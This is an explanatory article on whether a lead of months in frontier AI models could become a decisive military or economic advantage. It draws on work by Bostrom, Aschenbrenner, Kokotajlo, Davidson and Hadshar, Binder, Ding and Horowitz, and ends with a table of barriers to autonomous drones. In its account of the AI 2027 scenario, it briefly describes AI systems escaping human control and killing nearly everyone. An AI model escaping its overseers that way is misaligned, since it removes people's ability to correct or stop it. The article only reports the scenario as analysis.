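# Whether a short lead in AI models would be decisive in robots, drones and industry

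## What a decisive advantage is, and the steps from a model to a machine

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) models is decisive if it gives a country or company lasting military or economic superiority over a rival. Some governments, AI companies and scholars believe that a lead of a year or two, or even of months, could be enough. Others think that the rival would catch up, that the leader would fail to use its better models, or that the lead would matter less than the ability to build machines in large numbers. Most of the debate is about the United States, which is ahead in models, and China, which is ahead in making robots and drones.

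### Frontier models and leads counted in months

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, distinguishes frontier systems, which can plan, reason and coordinate across many subjects, from narrow ones that only recognise images or steer a weapon late in its flight. The paper adds that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs. The distinction still matters for machines because the software aboard a small drone is usually narrow, and a better frontier model helps it only indirectly.

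Leading laboratories released about eighteen frontier models, or roughly one every two weeks, during the eight months in which a commission worked on the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026). Because the best model changes often, analysts describe a lead as a length of time. They pick a test, note the date on which the leader's best model first reached a certain score, and wait for the follower's best model to reach it too. If the leader reached that score in January and the follower in September, the frontier lead on that test was eight months. The figure can differ from test to test, and it can also be different if a laboratory keeps its strongest model private. According to Pruet and colleagues, only a few countries make frontier models at present, with many groups not far behind.

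How much better the leader's models are depends not only on the length of the lead but also on how steeply capability is rising. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. If capability improves gently as developers spend more on it, a year's lead gives a modest edge. If it jumps, the same year could separate a useful assistant from a system that outclasses every human expert. They also allow for an intermediate case, a "spiky" AI with extraordinary ability in a few areas, such as breaking into computers, and ordinary ability elsewhere.

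### Three things that people call decisive

Military writers usually use "decisive" to describe a victory, but even then its meaning varies. In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory*, the strategist Colin Gray (2002) distinguishes operational, strategic and political levels. An operational victory settles a campaign but may not decide the war. A standard example is the American victory at Midway in 1942, after which Japan fought on for three more years. Even winning the whole war may not settle the underlying quarrel. Israel won the Six-Day War of 1967 quickly and completely, but according to *Indecisive Blitzkrieg*, published on the Australian defence site The Forge, it imposed borders that the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could not accept politically, and he responded with a long war of attrition. Decisive battles have been comparatively rare since 1815, according to *How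 Do Wars End*, a study from the French military research institute IRSEM, which says a strategy for a long war must include economic mobilisation and help from allies, among other things. Gray advises against treating decisive victory as all or nothing, since a lesser success can serve a government's purposes well enough.

The economic meaning is newer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines a decisive advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A country could hold such a lead without using force or intending to dominate anyone.

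The most demanding sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage*. Sytsma quotes the definition, a "level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Bostrom was interested in whether a single AI project might get to dictate the future. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), sets out the argument that a project gains the advantage when the gap between its capability and everyone else's grows big enough. Whether it then uses the advantage to form a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-making body at the top of the world, is a separate matter. Grace cautions that AI could outperform the whole of humanity and still give nobody this kind of advantage, if many different parties controlled the copies.

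The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology gives a decisive advantage depends on the era, since one that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a state that can ruin its rival but would be ruined in return does not dominate it.

World domination is also hard to test for, so later writers have tried to define a decisive advantage in terms they can check. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale says an actor has one when it can, alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing to develop its own. Unlike Bostrom, pimpale also requires a plausible political will to do so, because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. The advantage therefore depends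 on who holds the weapon, so a germ that killed nearly everyone might count for a terrorist group but would not count for a democracy.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a narrower term, "decisive military advantage", for the superiority that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all mental work) might give one state over states without it. For the advantage to be decisive, the leap in military capability must be sudden, because rivals could keep rough parity with a gradual one by running their own projects. The leap must also undermine the rival's existing deterrents, above all its ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

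A lead can be large without being decisive. In an abstract from Forethought's *Our research*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse consider whether the first country to build up industry in space could shut others out. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth there gives the first mover a "big but recoverable lead", and about a 5% chance that it enables a decisive strategic advantage. These are judgements about one industry, but the same distinction is worth making for robots and drones.

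### The chain from model to outcome

A frontier model is a file on a server. Before a lead in models can decide anything in the physical world, it has to pass through roughly five links:

1. **Better models.** The leader has AI that the follower cannot yet match.
2. **Better control of machines, or faster engineering.** The models make robots and drones more capable directly, or they help engineers design machines, parts and factories sooner.
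3. **Production in quantity.** Somebody builds the machines by the thousand or the million, with the motors, batteries, chips and metals that this takes.
4. **Adoption.** Firms reorganise their work around the machines, and armed forces buy them, train with them and change how they fight.
5. **An outcome that a rival cannot undo.** The result holds after the follower has had time to copy, adapt or retaliate.

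Later links can also strengthen earlier ones. Factories that adopt robots can produce more robots, and profits from selling machines can pay for the next model. A follower can also catch up at one link and stay behind at another. In the essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose efficient methods narrowed the gap in models. Such gains may not narrow the gap in how widely an economy uses AI, and they do not narrow the gap in infrastructure.

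Three terms recur wherever the chain reaches hardware.

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, in roughly human proportions, so that it can work in places and with tools made for people. Motors move its joints, and the software that directs them is increasingly a robot control model, an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

A small attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that drops a small bomb or flies into its target with an explosive charge. It is often battery-powered, with four rotors, and light enough for one soldier to carry. In the simplest version, a pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers it over a radio link or a thin optical cable.

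Drone autonomy is a drone's ability to navigate, recognise objects or act without a human operator. A drone has a little autonomy if it can hold its course for the last few hundred metres after a pilot has picked the target, and a great deal if it can search an area, select a target and strike it with no radio contact.

### A million drones

Suppose one country's models are a year ahead of its only rival's. The leading country wants a million small attack drones that can find and strike targets after jamming cuts their radio link. Its factories make 50,000 drones a year, and its rival's make 400,000. These figures are invented, and different ones could change which country wins.

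A one-year lead in AI models can become a wider gap in capability before anyone uses the models to build drones. Suppose the leader's models are just good enough to double the speed of its own AI research. Over the next twelve months, it makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The follower then reaches the same threshold, and its research doubles in speed too. The follower is still one year behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is twice as wide, and if every improvement speeds up the next one, the gap keeps widening.

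The one-year lead can also shrink at this point. The leader's companies might publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The follower might steal a model or use distillation, training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* states that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly", even though OpenAI has a commercial reason to believe in its lead. The rest of the example assumes the lead stays at one year.

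A frontier model is too big for the computer aboard a small drone, so engineers next use it to write the flight software and to train a smaller model that will fit. Suppose this cuts the programming from ten months to one. Test flights in fog, over forest and under jamming still take six months, because a better model does not make the weather change or crashes happen any sooner. The leader finishes in seven months. The follower, working with its older models, needs ten months for programming and six for testing, so it finishes in sixteen. With programming ten times faster, a year's lead in models therefore gives the leader a nine-month lead in working drone software.

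After seven months the leader has about 29,000 drones and the software to make them autonomous. Nine months later it has about 67,000, and until then nobody else has any autonomous drones. But the follower has been building drones too, and if it fitted them with adequate cameras and processors, it can load its software onto them in month sixteen and immediately have some 533,000 autonomous drones. If the production rates were reversed, the follower would still get the software nine months later, and would have an eighth as many drones as the leader.

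At a steady 50,000 drones a year, the leader needs twenty years to reach a million, while the follower needs two and a half. The leader's best hope at this stage is to increase its output. If AI let it double output every six months, it would reach a million in about two years and eight months, shortly after the follower, and would by then be building drones several times as fast as the follower. That growth would require machine tools, parts, and workers or robots, and a shortage of any of these could stop it.

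Adoption can use up what remains of the lead. The army has to buy the drones, move and store them, train units, and decide when a drone may strike without a person's approval. If that takes two years from the day the software is ready, the drones enter service in month thirty-one, well over a year after the follower finished its own software. Pimpale mentions the further risk that a new weapon may not work as intended outside the test range. An army that adopts quickly saves time and also gets footage of failures from every exercise, which engineers can use to improve the next version.

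Suppose finally that the leader uses its nine months to win a campaign. That victory would be decisive in the operational sense. It would not be decisive in Bostrom's sense if the follower rebuilds, fields its half a million drones and fights again, or if it could respond to defeat with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw the danger early might act before the drones were fielded. Katzke and Futerman expect states to interfere with a project once it is clear that the project will leave them helpless.

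### Where each view puts its weight

People who expect a short lead to be decisive mostly rely on the argument that AI research compounds, which concerns the first step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs it from its proponents' statements. In this view, AI systems take over AI research, and the leader's advantage over the follower then grows by itself. The leader applies its AI to weapons and industry, including drone swarms and automated factories, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Proponents expect sufficiently good AI to solve the problems in the later steps.

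A second group, including many of the senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, sees adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an unprepared military to a guest at a feast, saying that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". If this group is right, how soon a country's forces and firms can reorganise around a good model matters more than when the country first had the best one, and a follower with slightly older models could gain the advantage.

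Those who stress manufacturing think a decisive advantage depends on how many machines a country can build and replace, and on whether it controls the parts that go into them. They can accept that better software makes a better drone, but they expect other countries to obtain or match that software sooner than anyone can build a supply chain for motors and batteries.

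## The case that a lead of months would compound

A lead of a few months could matter more than it would at today's pace of technological progress. If AI takes over research and speeds it up, a rival a few months behind could have weapons and machines that are years behind in quality. Factories might then widen the gap, because robots that can do factory work can build more robots. The country that starts first could end up with several times the output of the other. Both parts of the argument require AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, which most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

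### Six months at ten times the pace

In the example of the million drones, AI doubled the speed of research, so a one-year lead amounted to two years of ordinary progress. The gap grows in proportion to the speed-up. If AI makes research ten times as fast, and the follower's models reach that point six months after the leader's, the follower ends up five years of ordinary progress behind. With a hundredfold speed-up, the same six-month delay would put the follower fifty years behind.

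Pruet and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up to show what faster science could do to military planning. If undersea sensing advanced ten times as fast from 2030, it would make a century of progress by 2040. Before the US Navy first deployed the last of its planned Columbia-class submarines, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. This is an illustration, not a forecast. In February 2026 they still thought there was little systematic research on whether frontier models speed up science.

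Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), part of the series *Situational Awareness*, that automating AI research would speed it up about tenfold. He starts with AI research because people do it entirely on computers, so automating it doesn't require solving robotics first. He estimates that better algorithms have been making AI about three times as efficient each year, or 100,000 times over a decade. He thought the chips available by 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory. He expects these automated researchers to achieve a decade of algorithmic gains in a year or less.

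Automated researchers would have to share the chips on which they test their ideas, so a million times as many researchers would not make progress a million times as fast. Aschenbrenner considers this limit on computing power the most important bottleneck. He argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of each chip, because they would make fewer mistakes, choose their experiments better and run more of them at small scale. The tenfold figure therefore rests on his judgement of how well they would use scarce computing power. He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury that he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, and if extra researchers helped that much, one would expect them to contribute more to the leading laboratories' progress than they do.

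Another worry is that good ideas become harder to find. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must add more research capacity than the next one needs. By Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, algorithms became about 100 times as efficient over four years, while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If that pattern continued, the next hundredfold gain would let a laboratory run 100 times as many automated researchers, but it would need only ten times as many to sustain the pace. The calculation leaves out the computing power laboratories added during those years, which probably accounts for some of the progress. Aschenbrenner argues that even if the acceleration eventually stopped, the first jump in the number of researchers would be large enough to bring a great deal of progress.

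### Ahead in ideas or ahead in time

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how large a lead would have to be to win a war. He assumed, as sceptics of a decisive advantage often do, that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many competing projects and no sudden jump. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, and pointed out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At ten to a hundred times the speed, thirty years would correspond to a lead of between three years and about four months.

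Kokotajlo thought a rich project could hold such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. He expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. On this basis, he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take a decisive strategic advantage.

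The thirty-year figure is the weak part of the historical argument. One reader replied that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel and munitions if it had fought in 1910, because no industry at the time could have supplied its army. Kokotajlo also miscalculated when he equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years.

A few months later he found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument in its original form. He had confused being ahead in ideas with being ahead in time. His corrected version compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The tenfold example above works the same way, because each side speeds up only when its own models are good enough. But if most of the acceleration comes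 from discoveries that everyone can use, it acts like a strong wind pushing both cars at once, so the distance between them grows a little while the time between them shrinks a lot.

Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, and then the whole field speeds up tenfold, with nine-tenths of all discoveries public. If the leader's private research is slightly better than the follower's, the leader might be 0.7 years of ordinary progress ahead after twelve months. At the new pace, the follower can make that much progress in less than four weeks, so the lead in time has shrunk even though the leader has more secrets than before.

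A lead compounds to the extent that the leader's progress comes from work its rival cannot see or copy. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for anyone who managed to keep it, but he no longer believed that keeping it would be easy.

### What the lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner is the most explicit about weapons. In another essay in the series, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He expects a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, while a lead of six months would equal only five years.

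Aschenbrenner argues that if the intelligence explosion (the period in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing still better AI systems) goes fast enough, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". A few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above that level. The first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's armed forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with fairly small drone swarms. He expects that, with more time, robot factories would produce billions of drones and enough missile interceptors to overwhelm any opponent. He believes the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed state.

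Aschenbrenner says he used to have some sympathy for the objection that slow progress in robotics would hold everything back. He now thinks the hardware is nearly good enough and that automated researchers would solve the remaining machine-learning problem. He still allows for "a few years of delay" while engineers test robots in the physical world and build the first ones without robot help. If the leader is only six months ahead, that delay gives the follower time to develop equally powerful AI before the leader has robots in large numbers. So a lead of months would have to be decisive through software or a small number of new weapons, unless it had grown much longer by the time the factories were running.

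In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors turned these ideas into a detailed story, *AI 2027*. An American company automates its own research, with a Chinese rival months behind. Both governments then set aside special economic zones where AI systems direct the building of robots and weapons. Pruet and colleagues group the story with Aschenbrenner's essays as work on how even a small initial lead could become decisive. In one of its two endings, though, the AI systems of both countries escape human control and kill nearly everyone. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress was running somewhat slower than in the story. He and many co-authors have since written *AI 2040*, a set of recommendations for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, which interviewed him about it, they imagine the United States and China becoming extremely open with each other about AI research so that neither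 feels forced to race.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". In January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the millions of chips needed to make it, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help make better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility, and said it was unclear whether the American monopoly would last.

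Amodei did not expect the United States and China to be evenly matched if they had equally good AI. China could devote more talent and money to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take "a commanding lead on the global stage". On this view, the United States needs better models partly because it would lose if China's were as good. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he was more concerned with what such power could do in the wrong hands. As SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he imagined swarms of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", with one powerful AI controlling them locally and a stronger one coordinating them across the world. He also thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successors without human help.

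Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026), which Amodei did not sign, describes a world in which Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. In this scenario, the American lead is 12 to 24 months by 2028 and growing. Anthropic expects it to grow because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because AI models will increasingly do that research themselves. The company argues that when a model gets better at targeting or coordinating swarms, a government could use the improvement in the field "in weeks, not years". That is believable for a software update to drones an army already owns, but much less so for designing a new airframe or building a million more drones.

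In the same paper, Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage". It also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Both points are more cautious than Amodei's 2025 suggestion of a durable advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from the controls it recommends, so its estimate of how much those controls could extend the lead is not neutral.

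### Robots that build robots

The economic half of the case does not need superintelligence. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this "industrial explosion" to begin later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A laboratory can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained it, but a company that invented the perfect humanoid robot would need years to make a million.

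In the first of their three stages, AI directs human labour. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI systems watch what they do, advise them as they work and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could double if most workers became as productive as the best ones, triple if most firms were run as well as the top firms, and double again if people whose office jobs had gone to AI took up manual work. Multiplying these gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to tenfold.

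Raising output tenfold without new robots would greatly benefit whoever had the best models, but this is the least certain part of the forecast. Some of the gains may overlap, since running a firm well partly means getting its staff to work well. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. And the gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

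Fully autonomous factories follow, and at this stage growth depends on how long it takes to double the number of robots. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast it could go if AI controlled the robots as well as people control their bodies:

- **From existing factories.** In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to a little under half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of it went into new buildings and machines, these would double in about two years. Better management by AI could bring this down to a year or less.
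- **From the price of a robot.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work, and if it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But somebody also has to build the factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this gives one to two years, or about one year if AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

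The note's main text gives a doubling time for robots of about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years", a difference that matters a great deal for a short lead.

Growth could then accelerate. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times, and a robot that costs half as much can reproduce itself in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. In their final stage, nanotechnology, microscopic machines build almost anything, and the doubling time might fall to weeks or days. They base this estimate on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. These animals show that such fast copying is physically possible, but not that engineers will learn to do it.

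### The calculation from 402 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar speed from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Binder's tables cover 402 American industries in 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

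The tables make it possible to ask how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it made to expand. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum rate. In a simplified form, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year, Ax is what the industries use up in production, and Dx replaces worn-out equipment. K is the equipment each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The aim is to find the mix of industries that maximizes g, with nothing left over for people to consume. The equipment includes robots and computer chips, so the economy produces its own labor.

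An invented workshop shows why this matters. It has $100,000 worth of machines and makes $180,000 worth of machinery a year. Materials and power cost $70,000, and replacing worn-out machines costs $10,000. If it has no wages to pay, the remaining $100,000 buys a second workshop, and a year later the two can buy two more. A workshop with human staff spends much of that $100,000 on wages, and even if it saved enough for a second set of machines, it would need a second crew to run them. Today's economy has the same problem. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

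Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year if there were no shortage of workers. He assumes the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers, with no new technology or superintelligence. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. Doubling would take 20 months if the economy kept half its output for human consumption, and closer to two years if it gave up fossil fuels.

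Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their estimate from existing factories, so the agreement between the two works is weaker evidence than it looks. Binder's version is stronger because it checks that the economy can make all the necessary parts and materials in the right proportions, whereas a single ratio for all manufacturing could hide a shortage of machine tools or electricity.

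### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal-sized rival will be producing four times as much by the time the rival begins. Binder concludes that a country with such an economy could make more weapons of every type, including drones, than its rivals, with hardly any defence workers or soldiers. The advantage depends on the head start divided by the doubling time. The table gives the leader's output as a multiple of the follower's, for economies that started equal.

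| Output doubles every | 6 months' head start | 1 year's head start | 2 years' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

When the economy doubles every year, a six-month head start gives only about 40% more output, and that ratio stays constant as long as both sides grow at the same rate. A lead of months would give a crushing industrial advantage only if the doubling time fell to a few months. If output doubles yearly at first and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, which is near the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, the doubling time takes four or five years to fall that far.

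Starting size matters just as much. A follower with eight times the leader's industrial capacity is three doublings ahead, so at one doubling a year the leader would need a three-year head start to draw level. Binder gets comparable growth rates from the tables of other advanced economies and thinks an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, so the follower could eventually grow just as fast. This doesn't settle whether it could also copy the leader's methods and catch up.

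Growth in the early years would be much slower than the maximum rate. Few autonomous robots exist today, and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. Binder modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors and found that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while investors bid up the price of machinery and factories hired more people. During this period, even a two-year head start would give the leader well under twice its rival's total output, although its lead in robots could be much larger.

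Construction also takes time, but Binder finds that the economy would still double in well under two years with the delays included. He is similarly unworried about tasks that resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that they can learn those tasks and are willing to do them. If the remaining tasks require a rare skill, such as setting up chip-making equipment, production could reach its limit much sooner.

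Binder also dismisses the objection that firms will be slow to adopt AGI. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years before firms use it everywhere is "a rounding error". That is a fair reply to someone who doubts that an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years matter to a country whose only advantage is a one-year lead. If its firms take three years to adopt robots and its rival's take one, the rival will adopt them first.

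This argument still depends on AGI. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, since remote work already includes spatial reasoning and controlling things in real time. But in August 2026 he wrote that existing systems were "not close to AGI", even though researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He also wrote that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. Partial automation brings much less than a proportionate share of the benefit. Aschenbrenner himself points out that if AI does 70% of a job, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck, and he expected the first, incomplete automated engineers to speed up AI research by only 1.5 to 2 times. At that speed, a six-month lead equals nine months to a year of ordinary progress.

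## The case that adoption matters more than invention

The view that adoption decides who gains from AI rests largely on the history of earlier technologies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies it mainly to economies, while Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, applies it to armed forces.

### Ding and the innovation fallacy

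Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) lists three features of such technologies: they keep improving, they have uses in many industries, and their full benefits depend on changes in other technologies. The need for those changes causes much of the delay between invention and full benefit. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which required new machine tools and people who understood electricity.

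Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, concludes that being first to introduce a major technology matters less than spreading it through the economy. He thinks the winners of past industrial revolutions won this way, often without the most advanced inventions. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he said that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to have their full effect. A country that spreads them well has higher productivity growth for longer and can turn the resulting wealth into military strength. Most of all, it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt an existing model for a hospital or a machine shop.

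Ding thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing commit what he calls the "innovation fallacy". They worry about who makes the breakthrough, expect it to change the balance of power within years, and look for its effects in a few glamorous industries. He thinks the United States cannot keep AI from China by refusing visas or restricting chips, because no country has ever monopolised a foundational technology. He would rather the United States fund community colleges and specialists who help small manufacturers use AI.

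In 2024 Ding thought the United States was well placed to stay ahead. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159. But these figures measure how ready a country is to use AI, not how much it does so. Despite having good universities and the best models, the United States ranked only 24th in the world for AI adoption in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, at 28%, far behind Singapore at 61%, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

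### What electricity did for armies

Ding and Dafoe looked for the same slow pattern in military history. In the 1890s people expected electricity to produce death rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought an electrical weapon would bring world peace. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns. Electricity also powered the factories that mass-produced weapons in the world wars.

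These effects came late. Engineers had a working dynamo in 1866, but even the leading armed forces did not widely adopt important electrical equipment until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship.

Russia's experience shows why a few early successes were not enough. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 its forces pioneered radio jamming. But Russia had too few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company of its own. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its troops had little signalling equipment and did not know how to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders. The Germans won the battle and took 100,000 prisoners.

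To check whether Russia was simply poor and badly organised, Ding and Dafoe compared its record with electricity to its record with submarines, which needed a small group of specialists rather than a whole electrical industry. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. Its best class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines there sank 15.

This evidence suggests that being first by a year matters little, but it doesn't favour the follower. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to reinforce the position of the strongest armed forces if they also have the strongest civilian AI industry behind them. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its gestation period will last until about the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they have studied only one case. Electricity also needed power stations, wires and motors,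 whereas a new AI model can run on computers that people already have, so AI's gestation period may end well before the 2050s.

### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money and the ability to change how its forces recruit, train and operate. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Innovations that cost a lot per unit spread slowly and favour rich states, although civilian demand can bring the cost down. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation also spread slowly, and whoever masters them first keeps the advantage for longer.

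Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main job, or lowers the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. The inventor can then lose its lead. In a 2018 article, Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British invented. The Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that it mostly used the carrier's planes to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan had invested less in battleships and realised that a carrier could strike on its own.

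Horowitz expected narrow AI to spread fairly quickly unless computing became very expensive, because businesses want it and software is easy to copy. Ding and Dafoe object that getting hold of a technology is not the same as adopting it, just as buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. Horowitz would accept much of this, since he also thinks reorganisation is difficult.

YRIS's *Book Review* of Horowitz's 2010 work points out that he never clearly defines organisational capacity, so it is easy to conclude that an army had it simply because the army succeeded. The review also argues that a state that badly wants a weapon will find a way to get it, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons. If so, an army that looks incapable of change in peacetime might change quickly under threat.

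In an interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz said that military history contradicts the assumption that "technical breakthroughs are the same thing as government adoption". He worries that American companies will lead in AI while their government is slow to use it, and that China will get the technology later but adopt it faster. He and Ding both stress adoption but differ on which country it favours. Horowitz accepts that AI equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would bring many breakthroughs, perhaps in hiding aircraft from radar or finding submarines, but nobody can know in advance which will come when.

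### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight overlapping groups and judged how a total war against an equal opponent would affect each. He did not measure how many months of delay each one causes.

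| Barrier | Example | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Senior officers built their careers on crewed aircraft | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices share responsibility for one weapon | Much faster decisions |
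| Politics | Congress has kept the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone for over a decade | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and other parts | More production, but the missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | An uncrewed Navy helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 | Faster approval, though commanders still want basic reliability |
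| Integration | Units need doctrine, trained crews and a way to keep drones clear of other aircraft | Still slow and complex |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to strike | Some faster approvals, but people still authorise force |

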